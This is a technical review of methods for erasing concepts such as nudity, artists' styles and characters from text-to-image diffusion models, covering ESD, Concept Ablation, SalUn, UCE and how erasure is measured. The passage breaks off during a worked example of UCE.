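# Removing concepts from text-to-image diffusion models: editing and steering methods, and what counts as state of the art

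## How text-to-image diffusion works, where concepts are removed and how removal is measured

Concept erasure changes a trained text-to-image model, or the way it runs, so that it no longer generates a chosen concept but still generates everything else. The target concept may be nudity, a particular painter's style, a film character, a celebrity's face or an ordinary object such as a car. Concepts the model should still generate are called retained concepts. Research grew quickly in 2023, soon after the open release of Stable Diffusion let people run a capable image model on their own computers. An early version, Stable Diffusion 1.4, is still commonly used to test erasure methods.

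Concept erasure is needed because image models can reproduce explicit content, recognisable people and copyrighted artistic styles from their training data. *VisualErase* (2026) notes that these web-scale collections of pictures and captions remain hard to filter exhaustively. Sexual imagery is the most pressing case, partly because models can produce it even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2023) prompted Stable Diffusion with a country's name followed by "body", generating 100 images for each of 50 countries. An automatic detector found explicit nudity in 35 percent of the images on average, and in more than 75 percent of those for Japan.

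For pictures of real people, there is now also a legal reason to remove concepts. From 2 December 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. It covers systems built for other purposes only if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Artists object to having their styles copied. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) describes how a prompt for art in the style of a named painter yields a passable imitation, and mentions the lawsuit that followed against the makers of Stable Diffusion. Characters and brand logos also raise questions of ownership.

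### From noise to image

A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise. During training, a program adds a random amount of Gaussian noise to an image, and a neural network learns to predict that noise. To generate a new one, the model starts from pure noise and subtracts a little of the predicted noise at each of many steps until an image is left.

Denoising every pixel takes a lot of computation. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) reduced it by moving the process into a compressed space. It uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained beforehand. The encoder shrinks an image to a small grid of numbers (the latent), and the decoder expands it again. Stable Diffusion follows this design and shrinks each side by a factor of 8, so a 512 by 512 pixel image becomes a grid of 64 by 64 positions. All the denoising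 happens on this grid, and the decoder turns the finished latent into pixels in one pass.

The prompt enters through a text encoder, usually the one from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The encoder turns each token of the prompt (a word or part of a word) into a vector. Write $c$ for these vectors, $z_t$ for the noisy latent at step $t$, and $\epsilon_\theta$ for the denoising network with weights $\theta$. Training then minimises

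$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\rVert^2\right],$$

the average squared gap between the true noise $\epsilon$ and the prediction. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 the denoiser is a U-Net, a network that processes the grid at several resolutions; the newer flow-matching transformers, such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, have a different architecture.

Text and image meet in the cross-attention layers of the U-Net. In each such layer the image supplies queries and the text supplies keys and values:

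$$Q=W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\qquad K=W_K\,c,\qquad V=W_V\,c,$$

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V.$$

Here $\varphi(z_t)$ is the layer's current features, one vector per image position, and $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. For the prompt "a red car", the layer compares each image position's query with the keys of "red" and "car" by a dot product. The softmax turns these scores into weights that sum to one, and the position receives the weighted sum of the tokens' values. At a position in the middle of the bodywork, most of the weight will go to "car", whose value vector then shifts the features there towards metal and wheels. A word's influence on the picture therefore passes through two matrices per layer, $W_K$ and $W_V$, which are applied only to the text embeddings.

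One more device matters for erasure, because several methods are a variation on it. A model that simply follows its prompt-conditioned prediction tends to produce images that match the prompt only loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a single network to predict noise both with and without the conditioning, by dropping the conditioning at random during training. At each generation step they ran the network both ways and combined the results:

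$$\tilde\epsilon=(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t).$$

Papers on erasure usually write the same thing with a scale $\alpha=1+w$:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t)+\alpha\left(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t)\right).$$

The bracket is the prompt's contribution to the prediction. With $\alpha=1$ the formula returns the ordinary conditioned prediction, and with $\alpha>1$ it amplifies that contribution, which increases fidelity but reduces variety. By Bayes' rule, if the predictions were exact, the bracket would be proportional to the gradient of $\log p(c\mid z_t)$, where $p(c\mid z_t)$ is the probability that a classifier would assign to the prompt given the noisy image. Ho and Salimans note that for real networks the bracket is in general not the gradient of any classifier. Still, it behaves enough like a direction "towards $c$" that reversing its sign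 moves the prediction away from a concept, using only what the model has already learned.

### Filtering the data, the prompt or the output

One alternative to editing a model is to leave unwanted images out of its training set, as the developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 did. Gandikota and colleagues report that retraining on the five-billion-image LAION dataset took 150,000 GPU-hours and that the new model still produced nudity. They tested versions 1.4 and 2.0 on Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), a set of 4,703 prompts that Schramowski and colleagues collected from real users of image generators. The prompts cover seven kinds of content, such as sexual imagery, self-harm and hate, often without naming it. A nudity detector flagged 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0.

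Users also reported that the filtered model made worse pictures. It is hard to know how much of either change the filter caused, since at that price nobody retrains a model just to isolate one cause. Filtering also has to happen before training, so fixing a problem found after release means paying the full cost of training again.

Checking the prompt takes almost no compute, but a prompt's wording doesn't reliably predict whether the image will be unsafe. In *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) had three annotators label images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from four prompt sets, and scored the prompts with Perspective, which rates the toxicity of text from 0 to 1. Only 1.5 percent of the I2P prompts scored 0.5 or higher, yet 41 percent of the images made from the I2P set showed nudity, violence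 or horror. In a set of prompts from the forum 4chan, every prompt scored above 0.8, but only 23 percent of the images were unsafe, perhaps because many of the texts were opinions with little in them to depict. Perspective rates comments for offensiveness, so a filter built to recognise descriptions of nudity would presumably do better. However, prompt filters are brittle against deliberate rewording, as *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) points out.

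The remaining option is to check the finished image. Stable Diffusion shipped with a safety checker, a classifier that withholds images it labels explicit. This is sensible when a company runs the model on its own servers, where users can't access the code, but nearly useless when the weights are open, because anyone can delete the call to the checker. Schramowski and colleagues found that the image site lexica.art returned the kind of images the checker blocks, apparently without restriction.

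Concept erasure is meant to fill this gap. It takes far less compute than retraining, and the hope is that users can't simply switch it off because it is built into the generator. It differs from machine unlearning in the strict sense, which tries to cancel the influence of particular training examples. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) explains that an erasure method has to suppress a concept wherever it came from, and can do so without identifying which training images taught it to the model.

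### Where one can intervene

The earliest place in the pipeline to remove a concept is the text encoder. If the encoder gives "nude" a vector similar to that of something harmless, the change affects every later layer. AdvUnlearn, for example, fine-tunes the text encoder. Xie and colleagues see an advantage in this approach because many image models use CLIP's encoder, so a method for altering it often works on other models too.

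The next place to remove a concept is the cross-attention weights, above all $W_K$ and $W_V$. Editing them changes what a word contributes to the image without changing the rest of the network, so they are a natural target when the concept has a name, such as a painter's. Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar car images, one generated from a prompt with the word "car" and one from a prompt without it. The contribution of cross-attention depended on the word, but self-attention, in which image positions exchange information with one another, contributed to the car's features in both images. Part of the ability to draw a car therefore lies outside the cross-attention layers, which limits what editing them can remove. For a concept like nudity, which appears even in images whose prompts don't include it, they recommend editing the denoiser's other weights and accept that the effect will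 spread more widely.

One can also leave every weight as it is and alter the activations, the intermediate values that the network computes on the way to each prediction. *RASteer* (2026) does this in the cross-attention layers. Or one can wait until the network has made its predictions and change how the guidance formula combines them. The crudest version, familiar to users as the negative prompt, puts an unwanted word where the empty prompt normally stands. Safe Latent Diffusion, or SLD, the method that came with I2P, keeps the empty prompt and adds a third prediction for a text $S$ that lists unwanted content:

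$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t)+\alpha\left(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t)-\gamma\right),\qquad \gamma=\mu\left(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,S)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t)\right).$$

The formula subtracts the term $\gamma$, which points towards the unwanted content. The factor $\mu$ sets the strength of the subtraction separately for each element of the prediction, and is zero where the prompt's prediction exceeds the prediction for $S$ by at least a set threshold. SLD starts subtracting $\gamma$ only after the first few steps, because those steps fix the picture's overall composition.

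The methods fall into weight editing and activation steering. Weight editing is done by fine-tuning or with a closed-form edit. Fine-tuning continues the training with a new objective. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) trains the model on negatively guided predictions, while Concept Ablation trains it to treat the target as a more generic anchor concept. A closed-form edit, such as Unified Concept Editing (UCE), computes new cross-attention matrices from a formula without further training. Steering includes methods like RASteer and, loosely, SLD, which changes the network's outputs between steps and leaves the weights unchanged.

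Other authors classify these methods differently, which can confuse readers comparing their tables. Chen and colleagues classify UCE as fine-tuning and group SLD with the safety checker as "post-hoc correction", although SLD acts while the image is still being generated.

Fine-tuning usually requires a separate run for each concept and produces another edited copy of the model to store. A steering method lets one copy handle many concepts. *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (2026) calls this the main advantage of working at generation time, and *RASteer* adds that one can undo and combine such edits freely. But anyone who has the weights and the code can also skip the steering step, which was the main argument in 2023 for writing the removal into the weights. Gandikota and colleagues claimed that even users with full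 access to the parameters could not circumvent their edit. Even if they are right, editing the weights protects only models that have not been released in their original form, and many people already have copies of the original Stable Diffusion 1.4.

All of these methods assume what Xie and colleagues call disentanglement, which means that the part of the model's internal representation holding a concept can be changed without affecting neighbouring concepts. Nobody has shown that this holds in general. Where it fails, a method either removes too little or removes other things as well, and researchers in this field take most of their measurements to find out which has happened.

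### What the measurements measure

*Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) gives three criteria for perfect removal: prompts for the target concept produce no recognisable trace of it, prompts for similar concepts produce what they did before, and on unrelated prompts the edited model is indistinguishable from the original in quality and diversity. No single metric covers all three, so papers report several.

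**Erasure rate.** The basic test is to generate images from prompts for the target and run a detector or classifier over them. There are two ways to turn the count into a score, and they give very different figures. Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025), in *EMMA*, a benchmark for erasure methods, use the share of images in which the classifier does not find the target. Chen and colleagues use the relative reduction against the unedited model,

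$$EP=\frac{N_{\text{origin}}-N}{N_{\text{origin}}},$$

where $N_{\text{origin}}$ and $N$ are the numbers of images with the target before and after the removal.

The two formulas can give very different results, as with the I2P counts above. Stable Diffusion 2.0 had 417 flagged images against 796 for version 1.4, a relative reduction of 48 percent. Assuming one image per prompt, the other formula gives version 2.0 a score of 91 percent, but it also gives the unedited version 1.4 a score of 83 percent. Version 1.4 scores this high because most I2P prompts have nothing to do with nudity. Annotators in the study by Chen and colleagues found nudity in 15.5 percent of the images that version 1.4 made from the set.

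Neither formula measures what replaces the target, so a model that generated grey fog for every prompt would score 100 percent on both. The scores also depend heavily on the prompts, because a test that always uses the target's name checks only the link between that name and the image.

Papers usually measure nudity removal by running NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts, on images generated from the I2P prompts. Some papers count flagged images and others count flagged body parts, which can number several per image. Both totals depend on the detector's threshold. NudeNet has no categories for violence or horror, and it can miss sexual images that don't expose any of the body parts it lists. Chen and colleagues compared NudeNet and three alternatives with their human labels. For their own benchmark they preferred a visual question-answering model, because users can describe the unwanted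 content to it in words. They attribute some of the remaining disagreement between people and detectors to abstract and artistic images, which people also judge differently from one another.

**CLIP score and FID.** To check that the rest of the model has survived, most papers generate images from the captions of COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The CLIP score measures how similar CLIP's embedding of each image is to its embedding of the caption; higher is better. The Fréchet Inception Distance, FID, compares two sets of images as wholes. An image classifier turns every picture into a feature vector, and FID measures the distance between the two clouds of vectors by their means $m_1, m_2$ and covariances $C_1, C_2$:

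$$FID=\lVert m_1-m_2\rVert^2+\text{Tr}\!\left(C_1+C_2-2\,(C_1C_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

A lower FID is better, but its meaning depends on the reference set. If the reference is real photographs, a lower score means the images look more photographic as a group, and an edited model can score better than the original. FID measured against the original model's own images shows how far the edit has changed the output, for better or worse. The prompts also vary. Wei and colleagues compare 40,504 COCO validation photographs with images generated from their own erasure and retention prompts, so their FID values aren't comparable with values from COCO captions.

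A larger weakness of CLIP score and FID is that they can miss damage to related concepts when measured on COCO captions, which describe everyday subjects such as dogs, kitchens and buses. A method that removes Van Gogh's style and also ruins Monet's can leave both scores almost unchanged, because hardly any captions mention Monet.

**LPIPS** (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares two images using the features of a pretrained network, and a low value means that they look alike. Erasure papers typically compare images generated from the same prompt and initial noise before and after the edit. A low value is good for retained concepts, while some papers want a high value for the target. LPIPS picks up local damage that FID averages away, but it also penalises harmless changes, such as the edited model drawing a different but equally good dog. A high value on the target shows that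 the image has changed, but not necessarily that the target is gone.

**Accuracy on retained concepts.** Evaluators prompt the model with the name of a retained concept, and a classifier checks whether it appears in the image. The score depends heavily on which concepts they choose. After "cat" is removed, a good score on "dog" or "tiger" would be more informative than one on "bicycle", which is easy to achieve. Wei and colleagues score random and similar concepts separately, with 10 or 15 random concepts and the 5 most similar ones for each target.

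The measures so far assume a user who isn't trying to get the removed concept back. Later work added adversarial prompts, found by algorithms such as Ring-A-Bell, UnlearnDiffAtk or P4D, and reports the **attack success rate**, which is the share of attempts that recover the concept. A high rate proves that the model can still generate the concept, but a low rate may mean either that the concept is gone or that the attack failed to recover it within its search budget.

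Papers report only a selection of the many available measures. Wei and colleagues tabulate nine method papers from 2023 to 2026. All nine test their methods on prompts that name the target concept, and eight report image quality. Only three use prompts that describe the target without naming it, and by Wei and colleagues' count, none checks the effect on similar concepts that should be kept. So when a paper calls its method state of the art, it normally means that the method has the best figure, or the best balance of two figures, in the paper's own table. The authors chose that table's base model, prompts, detector and competing methods, and often ran the competing methods themselves. Elsewhere the phrase means little more than "recent and well known", as when Chen and colleagues apply it to all thirteen methods in their benchmark.

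## Fine-tuning the model away from a concept: ESD

Gandikota and colleagues published Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) in March 2023, and most papers on concept erasure still compare their methods with it. ESD needs only a short text naming the target concept, not training images, because the original model supplies the training signal.

### The training target

ESD uses two copies of the model. One stays frozen, with weights $\theta^*$, while training changes the weights $\theta$ of the other. The aim is for the edited model to generate an image $x$ less often the more strongly the original model associates it with the target $c$:

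$$P_\theta(x)\propto\frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}.$$

The exponent $\eta$ sets the strength of the removal. Taking the logarithm and then the gradient, and applying Bayes' rule to the denominator, leaves only two quantities: the gradient for images in general and the gradient for images that fit the prompt. A diffusion model's noise predictions can stand in for both, which gives the training target

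$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t)-\eta\left(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t)\right).$$

This is the frozen model's prediction without the prompt, minus $\eta$ times the difference that the prompt makes. The loss, which *FlowErase-RL* (2026) writes out in full, is the squared distance between this target and the edited model's prediction for the same prompt:

$$L_{\text{ESD}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_{\text{target}}\rVert^2\right].$$

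Suppose a prediction consisted of two numbers instead of thousands. Without a prompt the frozen model predicts $(1,0)$, and with the prompt "Van Gogh" it predicts $(1,2)$. The prompt changes the prediction by $(0,2)$, so with $\eta=1$ the target is $(1,0)-(0,2)=(1,-2)$. Training therefore moves the second number for "Van Gogh" from $2$, past the unprompted value of $0$, toward $-2$. With $\eta=3$ the target would be $(1,-6)$, and with $\eta=0$ it would be $(1,0)$, as if the prompt were empty.

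Classifier-free guidance then enlarges the effect when the model generates an image. At a guidance scale of 7.5, which Gandikota and colleagues used for their nudity tests, the unedited model's prediction in the example would become $(1,15)$ and the edited model's would become $(1,-15)$, provided the edited model's unprompted prediction has stayed at $(1,0)$.

Notation varies between papers; for example, *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) writes the strength as $s_s$. Here $\eta$ is the positive number in the target formula above, so the target equals the ordinary guidance formula with $\alpha=-\eta$. As with ordinary guidance, the derivation would be exact only if the predictions were perfect.

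In each training step, the edited model first partly denoises an image from the target prompt. The frozen model then makes its two predictions for that image, and the optimiser moves the edited model's prediction towards the training target computed from them. Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 such steps, one image at a time, with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. To see what the training reverses, they passed the difference between the two frozen predictions through the image decoder, and the patterns of the style or object were clearly visible in the output. The same loss can also train newer flow-matching models if velocity predictions replace noise predictions, as *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes.

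### Which layers to train

ESD comes in two versions with the same loss. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u trains all the other layers of the U-Net.

ESD-x suits styles that people request by the artist's name. When Gandikota and colleagues removed Van Gogh's style with ESD-u, aspects of that style also disappeared from images in other artists' styles. ESD-x interfered with those other styles much less.

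The effect of ESD-x can partly carry over to other wordings, though. In a separate test, ESD-x was used to remove five paraphrases of the Eiffel Tower, such as "A famous landmark of Paris", and the models were then prompted for the tower by name. The tower appeared in 79 of 100 images from the unedited model and in 38 on average from the edited models, about half as many.

ESD-u worked better than ESD-x for nudity, which often appears unprompted. Gandikota and colleagues checked images from the sexual prompts in I2P with NudeNet and Q16, a general classifier of inappropriate images. They counted an image as inappropriate if either classifier flagged it. The rate was 35 percent for the unedited model, 23 percent for ESD-x at $\eta=3$, and 16 percent for ESD-u at the weaker setting of $\eta=1$.

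*Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* disputes that removing nudity requires training outside the cross-attention layers. It speculates instead that negative guidance is a poor training target, since other methods that rely on it, such as SLD, also had trouble reducing nudity below a certain level.

### The original experiments

To test style removal, Gandikota and colleagues chose four contemporary artists and the series *Ajin: Demi-Human*. They showed 13 participants five real works by an artist and a sixth image, and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the sixth was by the same artist. The unedited model's imitations scored 3.21, slightly above the 3.16 for genuine works by similar human artists. ESD-x lowered the score to 1.12, compared with 2.00 for SLD and 2.22 for a negative prompt.

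The participants also rated imitations of one artist after the removal of a different one. These scored 2.92 with ESD-x, 2.50 with SLD and 2.44 with the negative prompt, compared with 3.21 for the unedited model. ESD-x therefore did less damage to other styles than the other two methods. It isn't certain that it did any, because there were few raters and the confidence intervals for 2.92 and 3.21 just overlap.

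On the full I2P set, ESD-u with $\eta=1$ reduced the number of images with exposed body parts by 83 percent, from 796 to 134. General image quality seemed unharmed. FID against real COCO photographs improved from 14.50 to 13.68, perhaps because COCO contains no nudity. With $\eta=3$, FID worsened to 17.27.

The object tests showed more damage. Gandikota and colleagues trained ten ESD-u models, each to remove one class from Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised ImageNet classes such as "church" and "golf ball". They used a pretrained classifier to check 500 images per class. On average, accuracy fell from 78.2 to 12.6 percent on the removed class and from 78.2 to 63.2 percent on the nine others. Removing "French horn" reduced accuracy on that class from 99.6 to 0.4 percent but harmed the other classes most, reducing their accuracy from 75.8 to 49.4 percent. The classifier still recognised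 a church in 54.2 percent of images after "church" was removed, because the edit mainly removed distinctive details such as crosses and not the building itself.

A higher $\eta$ makes this trade-off worse. At $\eta=1$, removing nudity lowered classification accuracy on ordinary objects by 7 percent. At $\eta=3$, ESD removed 88 percent of the nudity and lowered accuracy by 14 percent, and at $\eta=10$ it removed 92 percent and lowered accuracy by 34 percent. Raising $\eta$ from 1 to 10 removed only a little more nudity but made the accuracy loss almost five times as large.

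### Choosing a replacement: Concept Ablation and SalUn

ESD's loss specifies what to move away from but not what the model should draw instead. Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, let the user choose a replacement. Their method, Concept Ablation, maps the target to an anchor concept, usually a broader one: Grumpy Cat to "cat", Snoopy to "dog", Van Gogh's paintings to paintings in general. Writing $a$ for the anchor prompt, the loss is

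$$L_{\text{CA}}=\mathbb{E}\left[w_t\,\lVert\text{sg}[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,a)]-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)\rVert^2\right]+\lambda L_{\text{anchor}}.$$

The factor $w_t$ weights the time steps. The stop-gradient operator "sg" makes the optimiser treat the anchor prediction as fixed, so that "Grumpy Cat" moves towards "cat" and not the reverse. The last term is the ordinary diffusion loss on images of the anchor. It is needed because "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat", so training on "Grumpy Cat" could otherwise change what "cat" produces.

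In the two-number example, if the model predicts $(1,0.5)$ for "painting", that becomes its new prediction for "Van Gogh". The model already makes this prediction for a real prompt, whereas ESD would change the "Van Gogh" prediction to $(1,-2)$.

To remove Grumpy Cat, Kumari and colleagues had ChatGPT write 200 prompts containing "cat" and generated 1,000 images from them. They replaced "cat" with "Grumpy Cat" in the prompts to get matching pairs. Training took about five minutes per concept. They also tried maximising the diffusion loss on the target, but this gradually turned images of the target into noise and harmed related concepts.

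The method also made the model less likely to reproduce training images it had memorised. For eight prompts that tended to produce a particular image, the share of close copies fell from 60.1 to 0.3 percent on average. Across the edited models, FID on COCO averaged 16.99, against 16.35 before editing.

After Van Gogh's style was removed, the prompt "starry night painting" still produced his *Starry Night*, and Monet's style sometimes got worse. *All but One* (2023) likewise reports that the effect of an anchor loss leaks into nearby concepts. Kumari and colleagues were more cautious about security than Gandikota and colleagues. They accepted that anyone with the weights could train the concept back in, and didn't rule out that someone could find a prompt to recover it.

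Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, restricted which weights the training may change. They compute the ordinary diffusion loss on images of the target and take its gradient with respect to every weight. A large gradient means that a small change to that weight strongly affects how well the model predicts the target. The mask

$$m=\mathbb{1}\left(\lvert\nabla_\theta L_{\text{forget}}(\theta^*)\rvert\ge\gamma\right)$$

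selects the weights whose gradient is at least $\gamma$ in size. By default $\gamma$ is the median, so half of the weights can change and half keep their original values. The training loss for the selected weights is

$$L_{\text{SalUn}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c')-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)\rVert^2\right]+\beta L_{\text{retain}},$$

where $c'$ is some other concept and $L_{\text{retain}}$ is the diffusion loss on data that should survive. Like Concept Ablation, this gives the target something to turn into, though $c'$ need not be related to it. It also covers retained concepts explicitly, which ESD's loss doesn't do at all.

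Fan and colleagues tested whether the choice of weights matters by applying a random mask to a small diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images. The model sometimes produced noise when asked for the removed class, and its images of other classes got worse. On Stable Diffusion, a classifier failed to find the removed Imagenette class in 99.82 percent of SalUn's images and 99.40 percent of ESD's. SalUn preserved the other classes slightly better, with an average FID of 1.22 against ESD's 1.49. SalUn's images also had the fewest nudity detections on I2P, followed by ESD's.

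Fan and colleagues report a surprisingly good result for ESD, with the removed class still found in only 0.6 percent of images. Gandikota and colleagues found it in 12.6 percent, using the same ten classes and also a pretrained ResNet-50 classifier. For "church", the two papers report 1.4 and 54.2 percent, respectively. Different ESD settings could explain the gap, but SalUn's narrow lead over ESD then depends on how Fan and colleagues ran ESD.

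### ESD in a 2026 rerun

A more recent comparison comes from Wu, Lu and colleagues, who proposed the steering method *RASteer* in October 2026. They tested it against ESD and six other existing methods in one pipeline, using official code or released weights with default settings, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the main base model. The seven existing methods did not include Concept Ablation or SalUn.

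The comparison has three parts. For nudity, NudeNet counts exposed body parts in images generated from the I2P prompts. For general damage, the nudity-edited models generate images from COCO captions, and FID and LPIPS measure how much these differ from the unedited model's images for the same prompts and seeds. The third part tests the removal of cartoon characters and artists' styles, using CLIP as a classifier to check both the target and three related concepts. All methods share a pipeline, so differences in prompts or detectors can't explain a gap between them. But the default settings may suit some methods better than others, and Wu and colleagues had an interest in the outcome.

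On I2P, the unedited model produced 612 body-part detections, ESD-x 274 and ESD-u 113. ESD-u's 82 percent drop is close to the 83 percent in the original paper. But Gandikota and colleagues counted 796 flagged images from the same base model, and there should be at least as many detected body parts as flagged images, so the two teams' detection or generation settings must have differed.

The total also understates how well ESD-u removed nudity. Of its 113 remaining detections, 87 were feet, bellies and armpits, and detections of female breasts fell from 182 to 10. ESD-x left 56 detections of female breasts, which supports the original advice to use ESD-u for nudity. But ESD-u changed other images more, with an LPIPS of 0.436 on COCO captions, compared with 0.330 for ESD-x. Several newer methods left fewer total detections than either, and RASteer left only 13.

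The damage to retained concepts was much easier to see with characters and styles. The table gives the percentage of images in which CLIP recognised each concept.

| Removed | Tested | Unedited | ESD-x | ESD-u |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Snoopy | **Snoopy** | 98.3 | 67.5 | 32.1 |
| Snoopy | Mickey Mouse | 99.6 | 88.8 | 83.3 |
| Snoopy | SpongeBob | 99.6 | 75.8 | 58.8 |
| Snoopy | Pikachu | 99.6 | 97.5 | 80.4 |
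| Van Gogh | **Van Gogh** | 99.6 | 37.1 | 58.8 |
| Van Gogh | Picasso | 99.2 | 87.1 | 76.2 |
| Van Gogh | Rembrandt | 96.2 | 87.5 | 66.7 |
| Van Gogh | Hokusai | 100.0 | 95.0 | 79.2 |

For Van Gogh, ESD-x was better in every row, consistent with the original paper. Neither variant worked well for Snoopy. ESD-x left him recognisable in two-thirds of images, and ESD-u removed him more often but also lost SpongeBob in about four images in ten.

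Much of this damage follows from the loss, which only compares predictions for the target prompt and so doesn't penalize ruining SpongeBob while removing Snoopy. *CRCE* (2025) identifies this failure to account for related or unrelated concepts as ESD's key limitation. But both characters depend on many of the same weights, especially in the layers that ESD-u changes, which operate regardless of the prompt.

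The loss also pushes the model away from more than the concept being erased. The difference between the predictions with and without "Snoopy" contains everything the word contributes, which presumably includes bold outlines and flat colours as well as the ears and nose. Suppose a prediction has three numbers, where the second represents Snoopy's own features and the third a cartoon look. If the model predicts $(1,0,0)$ without the prompt and $(1,2,1)$ with it, the training target at $\eta=1$ is $(1,-2,-1)$. Training therefore also pushes the model away from the cartoon look, which it needs to draw SpongeBob. Training towards an anchor such as "cartoon dog", whose prediction might be $(1,0,1)$, would remove Snoopy's features and keep the cartoon look.

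A larger $\eta$ pushes harder against both components, which fits the growing damage to ordinary objects in the 2023 experiments. The negative values don't correspond to any particular picture, which may be why, according to *All but One*, ESD tends to turn the target into something completely unrelated.

Removing several characters worsened the results. After Wu and colleagues used ESD-u to remove Snoopy, Mickey Mouse and SpongeBob, CLIP recognised Pikachu, which they had meant to keep, in only 41.2 percent of images. Snoopy also partly returned, with his recognition rate rising from 32.1 to 50.0 percent.

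The exact figures depend heavily on the base model. When Wu and colleagues repeated the Snoopy test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has the same architecture as version 1.4, ESD-u left him recognisable in 65.0 percent of images, about twice the earlier share. On version 2.1, the figure was 81.7 percent. Training settings also differ between reruns. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026), for example, trains ESD-x for 200 steps instead of 1,000, at ten times the original learning rate. The original authors also found that the loss harms neighbouring concepts, so that finding is well supported, but a single percentage for ESD is hard to interpret without knowing the base model and training settings.

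## Computing new weights from a formula: UCE, RECE, MACE and SPEED

ESD takes a thousand optimisation steps because its loss compares whole noise predictions, and no formula gives the weights that would produce a desired prediction. But the key and value matrices in the cross-attention layers only multiply text embeddings, so finding the matrix that best maps certain embeddings to certain outputs is a least-squares problem, solvable in one step. Closed-form edits solve this problem to remove a concept in seconds.

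### The least-squares edit: TIME and UCE

*Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023) introduced this kind of edit for a different purpose. Its method, TIME, changes the defaults a model uses when a prompt leaves something open, such as red for roses. The user supplies a source prompt, "a pack of roses", and a destination prompt, "a pack of blue roses". TIME then computes new matrices meant to give "roses" in the first prompt the keys and values it had in the second. It leaves out the extra token "blue", whose meaning the text encoder has already mixed into the vector for "roses".

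Let $W_0$ be an old key or value matrix, $c_i$ the source embeddings and $a_i$ the matching destination embeddings. TIME minimises

$$\sum_i\lVert Wc_i-W_0a_i\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W-W_0\rVert_F^2,$$

where the second term penalises every change to the matrix, whatever its direction. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 these matrices make up 2.2 percent of the denoiser's parameters, and TIME rewrote them in about 0.4 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

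The edits took effect in 88 percent of images from the source prompts, but they also spread to similar concepts. Orgad and colleagues tested each edit on related prompts that it should not affect. For example, an edit that makes dogs green should not make cats green. CLIP classified 90 percent of images from these related prompts as correct before the edits and only 68 percent afterwards. The penalty does not protect related concepts, such as cats, more than any other direction in the embedding space.

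Members of the ESD and TIME teams then developed Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which lets the user list the concepts to protect. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, minimise

$$\sum_i\lVert Wc_i-W_0a_i\rVert^2+\sum_j\lVert Wp_j-W_0p_j\rVert^2.$$

The $c_i$ are target concepts, the $a_i$ are their anchors, and the $p_j$ are the listed concepts to retain. The first sum maps each target to its anchor's old output, and the second keeps each listed concept's output unchanged. The anchor can be "art" when removing an artist's style, and is the empty prompt when removing nudity.

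Setting the derivative with respect to $W$ to zero gives

$$\sum_i(Wc_i-W_0a_i)c_i^\top+\sum_j(Wp_j-W_0p_j)p_j^\top=0,$$

and collecting the terms that contain $W$ gives the solution

$$W=W_0\Big(\sum_i a_ic_i^\top+\sum_j p_jp_j^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_i c_ic_i^\top+\sum_j p_jp_j^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

The inverse exists only if the embeddings span the whole space. UCE guarantees this by adding every coordinate direction to the list of things to preserve. If the list contains only these directions, weighted by $\lambda$, the formula reduces to TIME's.

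### A worked example

Suppose embeddings have two numbers and the matrix has a single row, $W_0=(2,1)$. The target is $(1,0)$, which now gives $2$ and should give $0$. The one listed concept is $(0.6,0.8)$, which gives $2\cdot0.6+1\cdot0.8=2.0$ and should continue to do so. Because the target's new output is zero, only the listed concept contributes to the first part of the solution:

$$W=(1.2,\;1.6)\begin{pmatrix}1.36&0.48\\0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}^{-1}=(0,\;2.5).$$

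The new row gives $0$ for the target and $2.5\cdot0.8=2.0$ for the listed concept, exactly as intended.

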